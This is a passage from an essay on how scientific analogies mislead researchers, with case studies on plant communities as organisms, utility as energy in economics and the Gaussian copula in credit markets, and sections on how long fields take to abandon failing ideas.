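In an invented example, 11 plots run down each of two hillsides where oaks and maples grow. Maples replace oaks gradually on one hillside and at a sharp boundary on the other. The table gives the percentage of trees in each plot that are oaks.

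| Plot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Sharp boundary | 95 | 95 | 90 | 90 | 85 | 50 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

A botanist who counts a stand as typical only if one kind of tree makes up at least 80 percent of it will leave out plots 4 to 8 on the first hillside and plot 6 on the second. The remaining plots on the first hillside form an oak community averaging 90 percent oaks and a maple community averaging 10 percent oaks. On the second, the averages are 91 and 9 percent. The two reports would be almost identical, although only the second hillside has two distinct communities. The mistake would be obvious to someone who kept all 11 plots, but counting the trees more carefully or visiting more hillsides with the same rule would not reveal it.

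Many European botanists chose uniform stands even though they did not think of communities as organisms. They wanted to classify vegetation and needed clear examples. The organism analogy made choosing typical stands seem natural, but ecologists might well have done so anyway.

### Surveys that kept the intermediate stands

In the 1950s two groups of American ecologists published surveys that could have shown either gradual change or sharp boundaries. In 1951 John Curtis and Robert McIntosh, of the University of Wisconsin, reported on 95 stands of upland forest in the south of the state. They selected stands by size, drainage and freedom from recent disturbance, but did not require them to match a recognized forest type.

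For each stand they gave every tree species an importance value, which combined its share of the trees, how widely it was spread through the stand and its share of the total trunk area. The values for a stand add up to 300. They also gave each species a number from 1 to 10 for its place in the succession, from trees typical of open, early woodland to sugar maple at 10. Multiplying each importance value by this number and adding the results gives an index between 300 and 3,000. For example, a stand with values of 150 for white oak (number 4), 100 for red oak (6) and 50 for sugar maple (10) scores 600 + 600 + 500, or 1,700.

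The stands spread along the index. If the forests had belonged to a few distinct types, the stands should have clustered around a few values. Black oak, white oak, red oak and sugar maple each reached its greatest importance at a different point and declined gradually on either side. Curtis and McIntosh called this pattern a continuum. By 1959 Curtis's group had surveyed more than a thousand stands of many kinds of vegetation in Wisconsin and found similar patterns.

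In a 1956 study of the Great Smoky Mountains, in Tennessee and North Carolina, Robert Whittaker used about 300 samples from different elevations and from sites ranging from damp, sheltered valleys to dry, exposed slopes. Whittaker arranged the samples by these conditions, without first sorting them into communities, and plotted how common each species was along the gradients.

Whittaker later set out four patterns that such a survey might find. Species might form groups that replace one another at sharp boundaries, as the comparison with organisms suggests, or groups that blend into one another. Each species might exclude its competitors at a sharp boundary without belonging to any group. Or each might increase and decrease gradually in its own way. The results mostly fitted the last pattern, and most species peaked in abundance at different points along the gradients. This is close to what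 Gleason had proposed thirty years earlier.

These methods had weaknesses too. Averaging neighboring samples can smooth out a real boundary. In 1966 the ecologist Rexford Daubenmire argued that surveys which mix mature forest with disturbed forest will show gradual change even where the mature communities are distinct. This was a fair criticism of some of the Wisconsin work, since few forests there were unaffected by logging, grazing and changes in the frequency of fires.

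Pollen from lake mud provided evidence that did not depend on choosing stands. Margaret Davis and other researchers used it to trace how trees spread north through eastern North America after the last ice age. Different kinds of trees spread at different speeds and by different routes, and some that now grow together arrived thousands of years apart, which is not how an organism's parts assemble.

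Ecologists kept the idea of succession after they stopped treating plant communities as organisms, just as biologists kept triplets after they dropped the comma-free code. Abandoned fields turn into woodland, often in a roughly predictable order, and some plants make a site more suitable for others. Sharp boundaries between communities also exist, particularly where the soil changes abruptly. Ecologists still speak of oak woods and prairies, but most use these names as convenient labels for parts of a continuum.

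### Ingrained analogies

Sullivan-Clarke (2015), in *Scientific Practice and Analogical Reasoning*, calls an analogy ingrained when a scientific community treats its correspondences as facts of nature. Such an analogy can determine what counts as evidence. The main historical example is the analogy between human races and species, which guided much nineteenth-century research on race. The analogy supported a ranking of races and contributed to policies that marginalized large parts of American society.

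One of Sullivan-Clarke's case studies is Samuel George Morton, a Philadelphia physician who collected human skulls, sorted them by race and compared the average volume of their braincases. Historians have argued over whether prejudice distorted his measurements. In 2011 a group of anthropologists remeasured about half of the collection and found most of Morton's figures accurate. But even accurate measurements could not test the analogy, because any way of sorting skulls produces group averages that usually differ somewhat, whether or not the groups are natural kinds. In 1962 the anthropologist Frank Livingstone objected, much as Gleason had, that human traits vary gradually from place to place and different traits follow different patterns, so a boundary that fits one trait does not fit the next.

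The concept fits the genetic code badly, because Crick stated the assumptions behind the comma-free code in print and said that they might be wrong. It fits plant ecology only in part, because Clements's comparison of communities with organisms was well known and critics attacked it openly. In 1935 the British ecologist Arthur Tansley rejected the phrase "complex organism" and proposed "ecosystem" for a community together with its physical surroundings. Many ecologists did take a narrower idea for granted, that communities are distinct units and that a trained person can recognize a good example of one.

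As a remedy, Sullivan-Clarke proposes exposing a community's assumptions to strong criticism, including from outsiders when its own members cannot provide enough. The example is Charles Darwin, who reasoned from the breeding of domestic animals to natural selection and warned that analogy may be "a deceitful guide". Leading philosophers and scientists objected to his methods as well as his conclusions. The historian David Hull considered this a misfortune for Darwin, but Sullivan-Clarke thinks it helped, because answering the objections made Darwin test the analogy and gave good reason for confidence in it.

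Criticism was not enough in plant ecology. Gleason had identified the doubtful assumption by 1926, but readers who accepted the usual descriptions of communities seemed to have a large body of evidence against his objection. They did not have a survey whose results could have supported him.

This suggests a way to look for unstated assumptions. Researchers can take each rule by which they choose, sort or discard observations and work out what their data would look like if the analogy were false. If the data would look the same, they are not evidence for the analogy. Researchers don't need to know the assumption in advance because they can start from the rules, which are usually written down or taught to students. The rule about typical stands fails this check, as the two hillsides show, and so does Morton's sorting of skulls. Nirenberg and Matthaei's experiment passes because the comma-free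 code implied that a message of repeated U should produce no protein.

An analogy that fails the check may no longer be a reliable guide, but the failure does not show that the analogy is false. Communities on the second hillside really are distinct, so a botanist who sampled only typical stands there would be right about them. The reasonable response is to collect data in a way that could give a different answer.

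The check also can't detect an assumption that affects how people think about a problem but not which data they collect. Goldstein describes such a case from around 1950, before Crick began work on DNA. Crick's ten-year-old son, Michael, invented a cipher and gave a page of it to Crick and the mathematician Georg Kreisel, who were sure they could read it. Michael had used several symbols for each of the most common letters, so the usual way to break a simple cipher, counting symbols, would not have worked. Crick and Kreisel had the whole page but gave up after about two days.

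## A missing counterpart: utility as energy and company default as death

A guiding analogy can fail when it has a missing counterpart, meaning that the source needs a feature to work and nothing in the target corresponds to that feature. Similarly, counting symbols could not have broken Michael Crick's cipher, because the method needs each letter to have only one symbol.

Most differences between source and target are harmless, but a missing counterpart is something the borrowed reasoning depends on that the target lacks. People can look for one before collecting any data by listing what the reasoning requires and checking whether the target has it. Missing counterparts are easy to overlook because people who draw up a table of correspondences start with the features that match.

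### Utility in the place of energy

In the early 1870s William Stanley Jevons in England and Léon Walras in Switzerland began to explain prices by utility, the satisfaction people get from goods. Their approach, which became neoclassical economics, depends on marginal utility, the satisfaction from one more unit. The first loaf of bread is worth more to a hungry family than the fifth, so the family stops buying bread once its money would bring more satisfaction elsewhere.

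Many of these economists took physics as their model. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth compared the principle of greatest happiness with the principles of maximum energy. In *Mathematical investigations in the theory of value and prices* (1892), Irving Fisher wrote that nearly every writer on economics compared it with mechanics. Fisher had studied under Josiah Willard Gibbs, one of the founders of thermodynamics, and went further than most by printing the correspondences in two columns. These are the main rows, slightly shortened.

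| In mechanics | In economics |
|---|---|
| A particle | An individual |
| Space | Commodity |
| Force | Marginal utility or disutility |
| Work | Disutility |
| Energy | Utility |
| Work or energy = force × space | Disutility or utility = marginal utility × commodity |
| Forces add as vectors | Marginal utilities add as vectors |
| Net energy = total energy − total work | Gain = total utility − total disutility |
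| Equilibrium is where net energy is greatest | Equilibrium is where gain is greatest |

Disutility is the unpleasantness of producing a good or paying for it. The table has no row for kinetic energy (the energy of motion) or the conservation of energy. Shells and Pebbles' *The History of Mathematics in Economics I* (2015) attributes both to Fisher, pairing kinetic energy with total spending, but the last row of the printed table is equilibrium. Much of the later argument about the analogy concerns these two omissions.

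In *Économique et Mécanique*, Walras (1909) set the equations for a shopper beside those for a steelyard, a balance with arms of unequal length. Two kilograms hung 10 centimeters from the pivot balance one kilogram hung 20 centimeters away on the other side. A shopper is similarly in balance when marginal utilities are proportional to prices. If a loaf costs twice as much as a glass of wine, the last loaf has to bring twice the satisfaction of the last glass. The only difference Walras allowed was that anyone can measure lengths and weights, but only the shopper can judge the satisfaction.

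### What potential energy requires

Lifting a one-kilogram book by one meter takes 9.8 joules of work against gravity, whether the book goes straight up or through the next room. Each height therefore has a single number, the book's potential energy, and the force of gravity is the rate at which that number changes. Mathematicians call this rate of change, taken in every direction, a gradient. If the work depended on the route, height would not determine a single potential energy, and someone could get energy from nothing by carrying the book up the easier route and letting it down the other.

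For prices to be the gradient of utility in this sense, the total satisfaction from a basket of goods can't depend on the order in which someone acquires them. Suppose a loaf brings 10 units of satisfaction plus 1 for each glass of wine the person already has, and a glass of wine brings 10 units plus 2 for each loaf. Taking the loaf first gives 10 + 12 = 22 units. Taking the wine first gives 10 + 11 = 21, so the basket has no single total. The totals agree only if a glass of wine adds as much to the value of a loaf as a loaf adds to the value of a glass of wine. With more goods, the same has to hold for every pair.

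Physics also has a conservation law. A falling book loses potential energy and gains an equal amount of kinetic energy, so the sum stays the same. *More Light and Less Heat* (Hands 1992) explains that an equivalent law in economics would require utility plus spending, or utility plus income, to stay constant. But utility and money have different units, so adding them means nothing until someone decides how much satisfaction a dollar is worth. Another problem is that people trade because it makes them better off, whereas the total energy of a falling book doesn't increase. A buyer who would have paid five dollars for a loaf but gets it for three gains two dollars' worth of satisfaction, and the baker may well gain too.

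The assumption of path independence thus may or may not hold for a given person, but conservation of energy has no plausible counterpart in utility.

### Questions from Laurent, Poincaré and Volterra

In 1900 the mathematician Hermann Laurent rejected the idea that anyone can measure satisfaction. Citing a later history, Vienneau (2007) reports in *Walras, Poincaré, Jaffé, and Mirowski* that Laurent also wrote to Walras and to Vilfredo Pareto, another leading economist, to ask why they felt entitled to treat utility as a potential.

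Walras replied in 1909 that physics was no better off, since a leading physicist had called masses merely coefficients convenient in calculations. This reply is only half convincing, because any two laboratories that compare the same pair of masses get the same ratio, while shoppers have no common scale for utility.

According to Henri Poincaré Papers' *4-83. Léon Walras* (2023), Laurent's criticism led Walras to seek the opinion of Henri Poincaré, perhaps the most eminent mathematician in France, in September 1901. Poincaré sent a friendly reply, which Walras later published. He wrote that a person can say that one satisfaction is greater than another, but not that it is twice as great. Temperature had once been similar, because the scale based on the expansion of mercury was arbitrary, and any other scale that increased with it would have worked as well. Economists could therefore put an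 arbitrary measure of satisfaction into their premises, as long as they eliminated it from their conclusions. Poincaré thought that treating people as infinitely selfish might do as a first approximation, much as physicists ignore friction, but that treating them as infinitely far-sighted perhaps called for some reservations.

Poincaré did not mention conservation in this letter, but the argument about temperature undermines it. If any scale that preserves the order of satisfactions is acceptable, a sum of utility and money that stays constant on one scale will change on another.

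The mathematician Vito Volterra raised the question of path independence in *L'economia matematica ed il nuovo manuale del prof. Pareto* (1906), his review of Pareto's new textbook. The textbook had replaced measurable utility with indifference lines, which connect baskets that a person finds equally good. Volterra approved of the change but found a gap. One can always find a utility function that fits the rates at which a person would swap one good for another when there are only two goods, but there may be none when there are three or more.

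Suppose someone always counts a glass of wine as worth one piece of cheese. A loaf is worth one piece of cheese when there is no wine in the house, and two pieces when there is a glass to drink with it. The person starts with a loaf, some cheese and no wine, and makes four swaps at these rates:

1. The loaf for one piece of cheese.
2. One piece of cheese for a glass of wine.
3. Two pieces of cheese for a loaf.
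4. The wine for one piece of cheese.

The person again has a loaf and no wine, but one fewer piece of cheese. Each swap seemed to leave the person as well off as before, but the whole circuit left them worse off, so no utility function fits these preferences. Volterra noted that Pareto had examined the question in earlier work, using closed-cycle reasoning typical of the study of energy, and wished the textbook had included that analysis. Pareto accepted the criticism and worked out a theory in which the order of consumption matters.

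Fisher had seen the difficulty in 1892. Three pages after the table, the book states the conditions that must hold for a total utility to exist. Fisher thought the theory of prices could do without this quantity because it uses only the direction in which each person would most like to move, not the amount of satisfaction gained. Shells and Pebbles, following Mirowski, suggests that Gibbs probably warned Fisher about these conditions and that Fisher didn't see the point. But the book shows that Fisher understood them well enough to try to avoid depending on them.

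### Mirowski's charge and the replies

In *More Heat Than Light* (1989), the historian of economics Philip Mirowski argued that the early neoclassical economists had copied the physics of energy and written "utility" where physicists wrote "energy". Hands quotes Mirowski's verdict that they did so in a "shoddy and slipshod manner". On this view, their successors could not apply the analogy in full, because the conservation law makes no sense for utility, and they could not drop it, because nothing else held their theory together or supported its claim to be a science.

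Some critics disputed the history. Mouchot (1998), in *A Comment on Philip Mirowski's Analysis of Utility Theory*, points out that the founders openly compared their equations with those of physics, but that Mirowski went beyond their statements in calling the theory purely a transposition. Walker (1991), in *Economics as Social Physics*, finds Mirowski's theses untenable and notes that the book leaves out many features of neoclassical theory. Hands thinks Mirowski proved the borrowing from physics, especially for Jevons and Fisher, but adds that other ideas also shaped economics, such as the invisible hand and the habit of explaining everything through individuals.

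The mathematical reply matters more, because an idea can have a bad origin and still be sound. A shopper who picks the best basket that a budget allows is solving a constrained maximization problem. This requires a ranking of baskets and a spending limit, but no conserved quantity. Smith and Foley (2008), in *Classical thermodynamics and economic general equilibrium theory*, quote the economist Paul Samuelson, who asked in 1960 why laws like those of thermodynamics should hold in economics.

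Constrained maximization also has testable conditions of its own. Suppose the price of tea rises by a cent and a household gets just enough extra income to stay as well off as before. The change in its purchases of coffee must then equal the change in its purchases of tea after a similar one-cent rise in the price of coffee. In symbols, the expression

∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ × ∂xᵢ/∂M

has to keep its value when goods i and j change places. Here x is the amount bought, p the price and M the household's income. The first term is the effect of the higher price, and the second is the effect of the compensation. With two goods the condition holds automatically for any household that spends its whole income and cares only about relative prices. With three or more it can fail, which agrees with Volterra's remark, and a household that fails it is not maximizing any fixed utility function. A second condition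 is that a compensated rise in the price of a good never makes the household buy more of it.

Hands shows that neither condition makes prices the gradient of utility. Prices are that gradient only if the price a person will pay for tea responds to the quantity of coffee exactly as the price they will pay for coffee responds to the quantity of tea, with no adjustment for income. This requirement is much stronger and generally does not hold. Among other things, it implies that a household with 10 percent more income would increase its purchases of potatoes and foreign holidays by the same percentage.

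So Mirowski was right that the comparison with energy breaks down when economists take it literally, and the defenders are right that the theory of the individual shopper doesn't take it literally. His criticism applies more to the theory of whole markets. A ball in a bowl settles at the bottom because its potential energy falls as it rolls down, and economists hoped to show that prices settle similarly, rising where demand exceeds supply and falling where supply exceeds demand. The stronger condition would have made such a market behave simply and predictably. But Hugo Sonnenschein, Gérard Debreu and others showed in the 1970s that with only the weaker conditions, the combined demand of many utility-maximizing shoppers can follow almost any pattern. A market may have several equilibria, or one that prices never reach. Hands interprets this history to mean that economists wanted results that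 only the full analogy could provide, but knew they couldn't accept its conditions. This is good evidence that the missing feature misled people about markets, but it doesn't support Mirowski's broader claim that it misled them about the whole of economics.

Smith and Foley find that the comparison works in economies where everyone values one good, such as money, at a constant rate. Prices there behave like a balance of forces, and Smith and Foley construct an exact economic equivalent of entropy, which measures the gains from trade. In Physics Today in 1991, the physicist Philip Anderson likewise compared utility to a Lyapunov function, a quantity that changes in only one direction as a system settles down. In Smith and Foley's version, the fixed stock of goods corresponds to energy, because trade moves goods around without creating or destroying any. The founders had matched energy with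 utility instead.

### A formula for linked deaths

Anderson had worked with economists and observed that the builders of neoclassical theory were often the most worried about its weaknesses. Many users of the Gaussian copula, a formula that became notorious after the 2008 financial crisis, were worried about it too.

In the late 1990s, banks needed to estimate how likely companies were to default (fail to repay their debts) together, because the banks were selling collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO divides the payments from a pool of loans or bonds among several groups of investors. One group bears the first losses, while the safest group loses money only if a large part of the pool defaults. The value of the safest group's share therefore depends heavily on whether defaults come in clusters.

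In *On Default Correlation* (2000), David X. Li, then at the RiskMetrics Group, treated a company's default as a kind of death. He gave each company a "time-until-default", which corresponds to a person's remaining lifetime. Actuaries already had methods for linked lifetimes, because some pensions continue until both members of a couple have died. They can't treat the two deaths as independent, since people are more likely to die soon after losing a spouse. Puccetti and Scherer's interview with Li, *Copulas, credit portfolios, and the broken heart syndrome* (2018), refers to this effect in its title.

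MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, trace Li's main tool, the copula, to actuarial science. A copula is a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint one. An actuary can work out from ordinary tables how long husbands live and how long wives live, and then use a copula to express how strongly the two lifetimes are linked. Li took each company's separate risk of default from market information, such as the price of its bonds. With the Gaussian copula, the probability that companies A and B both default within a year is

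Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(F_A), Φ⁻¹(F_B); ρ).

F_A and F_B are the two separate probabilities. The function Φ⁻¹ turns each into a cutoff on a bell curve, so that 5 percent becomes a point 1.64 standard deviations below the average. Each company gets an imaginary score, drawn at random from the bell curve, and defaults if the score falls below its cutoff. The correlation ρ measures how closely the two scores move together, with 0 for unrelated scores and 1 for identical ones. Φ₂ is the probability that both scores fall below their cutoffs.

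### Two coin tosses and two disasters

Calculating Φ₂ usually takes a computer, but the answer is exact when each event has a probability of one half:

joint probability = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ) ÷ 2π.

The reason is geometrical. Many pairs of unrelated scores, plotted on a plane, form a round cloud of dots. Each event covers the half of the cloud on one side of a line through the center, and both events happen in the wedge where the two halves overlap. Without correlation, the lines cross at right angles, so the wedge takes up 90 of the 360 degrees, or 25 percent. Positive correlation turns one line and widens the wedge, to 120 degrees (33.3 percent) at a correlation of 0.5 and 180 degrees (50 percent) at a correlation of 1.

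Defaults are much rarer than heads in a coin toss. The table keeps the correlation at 0.5 and makes the events rarer.

| Chance that each company defaults | Chance that both default | Chance that B defaults if A does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 0.13% | 12.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.0054% | 5.4% |

The last column continues to fall toward zero. With a Gaussian copula, events that are rare enough are almost independent at any correlation below 1. A copula based on Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with more extreme values than the Gaussian, also gives exactly 33.3 percent in the coin-toss case, but its last column levels off at about 25 percent. Since a deep recession hurts nearly all companies at once, the Gaussian copula is likely to understate how often many companies default together, which determines whether the safest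 investors lose money.

This defect did not come from the work on couples. *Modelling stochastic mortality for dependent lives* (Luciano, Spreeuw and Vigna, 2008) used a different family, Archimedean copulas, for the deaths of husbands and wives. The Gaussian copula had the practical advantage of agreeing with CreditMetrics, a method already in use for estimating default correlation.

### What couples have and companies lack

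An actuary can choose a copula for couples because insurers have records of thousands of couples. Except in an epidemic or a war, deaths in one couple are mostly independent of deaths in another, so each couple is a separate trial. The actuary can count how often both members die within a few months of each other and reject a copula that predicts the wrong frequency.

No comparable records exist for companies. Any two companies default together at most once, and most never do. Combining many pairs helps only to a limited extent because a recession affects all of them, so ten years with one recession are closer to a single trial than to thousands. In *Correlated Default Processes*, Das and Geng (2004) tested different copulas on data for hundreds of companies and judged them partly by the behavior of extremes. But their data were estimated probabilities of default from 1987 to 2000, a period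 with only one American recession.

Bankers therefore had to get the correlation from elsewhere. They increasingly worked backward from the prices that traders paid for shares of a CDO, finding the correlation at which the formula gave the market price. They couldn't then use that correlation to check whether the market price was right.

The choice of correlation could matter a great deal. Oldrich Vasicek had developed a version of the model for large pools of loans before Li introduced copulas. For a very large pool in which each company has a 5 percent chance of defaulting and every pair has the same correlation, his version gives a 0.4 percent chance that more than a fifth of the pool defaults if the correlation is 0.1, and a 4.3 percent chance if it is 0.3. The risk to the safest investors rises more than tenfold, even though each company's chance of defaulting stays the same.

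Couples also differ from companies in that a better pension formula doesn't lead people to take up dangerous habits, whereas a formula that makes loans easier to sell may lead lenders to make riskier ones. As MacKenzie and Spears note, sociologists of finance have long argued that models affect markets as well as describing them. An actuary can use old records of deaths for years, but old loan records may be a poor guide to the loans that banks make once they have the formula.

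### Why banks kept using it

Salmon's *Recipe for Disaster* (2009) told the public that Li's formula helped bring down the financial system. In this account, bankers ignored warnings about the formula's limits because it was making them so much money, and the managers who could have stopped them didn't understand the objections. There had been public warnings. *copula mori* (The Rumpus, 2009) recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2005 on a formula that had "burned" some big investors. *Canada's contribution to the financial crisis*, in Maclean's, adds that people largely ignored warnings, including Li's own.

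Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, drew on 114 interviews with people who worked with these models or in the markets that used them. Twenty-nine of the interviews took place before the crisis began in the summer of 2007 and gave people an obvious motive to say that they had always had doubts. Eight of those 29 were with quants, the specialists who build and adapt financial models.

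In a companion article, MacKenzie and Spears report that the quants had reservations about the formula, and some denied it was really a model. They judged it against the theory of options that Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published in 1973. That theory sets the price of an option equal to the cost of a portfolio that would produce exactly the same payments, because any other price would let someone make a profit without risk. The Gaussian copula had no comparable argument behind it, but nearly all the quants kept using it.

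MacKenzie and Spears attribute this to how banks work. Traders at different banks needed a common language for comparing prices, and a bank's risk managers needed an agreed value for each deal. Bonuses mattered most, because an accepted model let a bank record the expected profit from a deal that would run for years and pay traders a share of it straight away. A quant who preferred a better formula would have had to persuade colleagues, risk managers and other banks to change too. In *Quants, Models, and the Blame Game* (2012), the data scientist Cathy O'Neil wrote that far too few people notice such pressures on quants.

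The popular account and the interviews agree more than they seem to. Salmon also thought that specialists had raised objections and that profits gave banks a reason not to listen. The interviews are mainly evidence that the people using the formula were not fooled by it. They don't show that the formula was harmless, and MacKenzie and Spears accept that it was implicated in the crisis. Rating agencies used similar models to judge CDOs, so unrealistic assumptions about joint defaults probably made some CDOs look safer than they were. But it is much harder to show that a better formula would have prevented the crisis. The largest losses came from CDOs based on home mortgages, after house prices had fallen across the United States and banks had borrowed heavily to invest.

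Career concerns had also helped keep physicists working on the vortex atom, but those physicists generally hoped it was true, while many quants used a formula they didn't believe in. When people need a shared method to trade or get paid, its wide use is weak evidence that they trust it.

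## How long scientists take to notice

People in a field can see a problem long before they act on it. Many quants distrusted the Gaussian copula before the 2008 crisis but kept using it. The noticing delay is the time between the first recorded sign that an analogy is breaking down and the point when most researchers drop it or restrict its use. Among the analogies below, it ranges from about a year to about eighty years.

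| Analogy | First recorded sign | Decisive test | Dropped or restricted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat as a conserved fluid | 1798, Rumford's cannon | 1845, Joule's paddle wheel | 1850–51 | About 52 years |
| Spectral lines as overtones | 1871, hydrogen's fourth line | 1881, Schuster's count | About 1885 | About 14 years |
| Atoms as vortex rings | 1877, Maxwell on the heating of gases | About 1887, Kelvin on instability | About 1890 to 1898 | 13–21 years |
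| Light as a wave in an ether | 1881, Michelson's first attempt | 1887, Michelson and Morley | 1905 to about 1911 | 24–30 years |
| Utility as energy | 1892, Fisher's conditions | 1906, Volterra (shoppers); 1970s, Sonnenschein and others (markets) | Soon after each | About 14 years for shoppers, 80 for markets |
| Plant community as organism | 1926, Gleason's objection | 1951–56, surveys in Wisconsin and the Smokies | About 1960 | About 34 years |
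| Nucleus as liquid drop | About 1933, magic numbers | 1948, Goeppert Mayer's evidence | 1949 | About 16 years |
| Heredity as a comma-free code | 1961, the all-U message | 1961, the same experiment | By 1962 | About a year |
| Company default as death | By 2005, trading losses | 2007–08, the crisis (a partial test) | No clear date | Unclear |

Some of these dates depend on what counts as a sign. In 1798 Benjamin Thompson, Count Rumford, reported that boring a cannon with a blunt drill gave off heat for as long as horses kept turning it, so the supply seemed endless. Supporters of caloric replied that the drill was squeezing the fluid out of the metal. If Joule's experiment was the first real sign, the delay shrinks from 52 years to about five. The end date is also debatable, since the historian Stephen Brush has argued that a wave theory of heat was already displacing caloric in the 1830s.

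The ether's delay would grow to almost a century if we counted from Arago's starlight experiment of 1810, but that seems unfair to Fresnel, whose explanation of the result later led to a successful prediction. Historians disagree about when the vortex atom theory ended. Kragh writes in *The Vortex Atom* that most researchers had abandoned it by about 1890, though he extends its lifetime to about 1898. Molinari holds that it remained credible for more than a decade after Kelvin recognized the trouble in 1887.

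Each delay can be divided into the time before the decisive test and the time after it. Rumford's cannon experiments came 47 years before Joule's paddle wheel experiment, after which physicists took only five or six years to give up caloric. They took about 15 years to collect good evidence on magic numbers and one more to find the shell model. Ecologists took 25 years to begin the surveys that could test Gleason's objection, and about nine to accept the results. In all three cases, most of the delay came before anyone had made the observations that could settle the question. The ether was different, because physicists kept it for at least 18 years after Michelson and Morley's result.

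### Evidence, rivals, mathematics and careers

How long scientists wait for a decisive test depends largely on how easily they can get direct evidence. The comma-free code lasted only four years because a biochemist could put an artificial message in a test tube and see what it produced. Heat from friction was easy to notice but hard to measure. Water that falls 100 feet and comes to rest warms by only about an eighth of a degree Fahrenheit, so Joule needed unusually good thermometers.

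A case not in the table also suggests that quick experiments shorten the delay. In *Testing Philosophical Claims about Science*, the philosopher David Hull describes how the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan began breeding fruit flies to support a set of beliefs about heredity. The results eventually led Morgan to abandon nearly all of those beliefs, one after another.

But researchers also need a reason to look. Ecologists in 1926 could already identify trees, measure trunks and do a good deal of arithmetic, which were the skills the Wisconsin surveys of 1951 required. They lacked a reason to spend their summers in forests that the usual descriptions treated as mere transitions.

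A rival theory matters more once scientists have found contrary evidence. Thomson gave up caloric soon after Clausius showed how to keep Carnot's results without it. Believers in the vortex atom had no good alternative before 1897, and believers in the ether had none before 1905. But a rival isn't always enough. Gleason offered one in 1926, and most ecologists did not accept it for decades.

Mathematical appeal is a weaker explanation for how long scientists keep an analogy. It probably helped the vortex atom last, but the comma-free code was at least as elegant, and its inventors gave it up almost at once. Elegance may prolong the use of an analogy mainly when nobody can test it.

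Careers and institutions differed in much the same way. Many people's work depended on the vortex atom or the default formula, while Crick had plenty of projects besides the comma-free code. But the vortex atom also had attractive mathematics and no rival, and evidence about it was hard to get, so we can't tell from its history which of these factors mattered most. Studies done for other purposes offer some help.

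### Facts that became anomalies later

Lightman and Gingerich (1992), in *When Do Anomalies Begin?*, argue that scientists sometimes recognize an anomaly, a fact that the accepted theory can't easily explain, only after a new theory explains it. They call this retrorecognition and illustrate it with five historical cases. In each, scientists knew a fact but ignored it or accepted it as the way things are. After a new theory explained the fact, they began to see it as an objection to the old theory.

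The longest case concerns Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. In Ptolemy's astronomy, from about the year 140, each planet moves on a small circle whose center travels around the Earth. Mars is brightest, and so presumably nearest, when it is opposite the Sun in the sky. Ptolemy had to set the speed of the small circle to make this happen every time, although nothing about an Earth-centered system required it. If the planets orbit the Sun, it follows from geometry, because Mars is opposite the Sun when the Earth passes between them, which is also when Mars is closest. The earliest person Lightman and Gingerich found who called Ptolemy's assumption odd was Gemma Frisius, an astronomer of the generation after Copernicus, some 1,400 years after Ptolemy.

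In a modern case, most cosmologists took 12 years to recognize a problem. In 1969 the physicist Robert Dicke pointed out that the energy of the universe's expansion and the energy of its gravity must have matched at the start to about one part in 10⁵⁹ to be as close as they are today. Few cosmologists regarded this as a problem until 1981, when Alan Guth proposed that a brief burst of very rapid expansion would have produced the match. The physicist Charles Misner explained his earlier lack of interest by saying, "I just couldn't see how to play with those equations." The other three cases are the fit between the coasts of Africa and South America, animals poorly suited to their surroundings, and the fact that heavy and light bodies fall equally fast.

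Lightman and Gingerich suggest three causes of the delay: one peculiar fact is hard to pick out among thousands, people tend to ignore problems they have no idea how to solve, and scientists are reluctant to change their explanations. These causes are consistent with the importance of rival theories in the table, but five cases picked to illustrate a pattern can't show how common it is. The article also mentions a counterexample. When Ernest Rutherford's group found that some alpha particles bounce backward off atoms, physicists soon saw that the prevailing model of the atom had a serious problem.

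Among the cases involving guiding analogies, the magic numbers fit the pattern best, since most physicists treated them as a side issue until the shell model explained them. Plant ecology and the vortex atom fit it poorly, because Gleason and Maxwell stated their objections clearly and early. Retrorecognition also means that the true delays may be longer than the table shows, since nobody records a first sign of trouble when a fact doesn't seem strange.

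### Waiting for a generation to die

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die and younger people grow up with it. If so, delays in acceptance should last about as long as careers, and older scientists should change their minds last.

In *Planck's Principle* (1978), David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested whether age affects scientists' acceptance of new ideas, using British scientists' reactions to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, reports that the study followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence on whether they accepted evolution. However, the small minority who still rejected it after 1869 were almost ten years older, on average, than those who had accepted it. Among those who accepted evolution,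 age made no difference to how quickly they did so. Most of the field changed its mind within a decade, far too quickly for deaths to explain the shift.

The sociologist Peter Messeri found the opposite of Planck's pattern in the early years of plate tectonics. Among 96 North American earth scientists, those who had accepted by 1963 that continents move were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. The difference reversed only after 1966, when strong evidence had made the theory respectable. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* suggests that older geologists had more secure jobs and so risked less by holding an unorthodox opinion.

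*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) is the largest test of how leading scientists affect their fields. It studied 452 eminent life scientists in the United States who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. Software grouped papers into narrow subfields by their keywords, titles and abstracts. The study compared 3,076 subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

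After a death, the number of papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Within five years the increase had offset the decline. The newcomers published about 38 percent more papers that ranked in the top 1 percent for citations, but no more in the bottom quarter. They worked on the subfield's central topics but brought in ideas from elsewhere, since the growth came from papers that cited no other work in the subfield.

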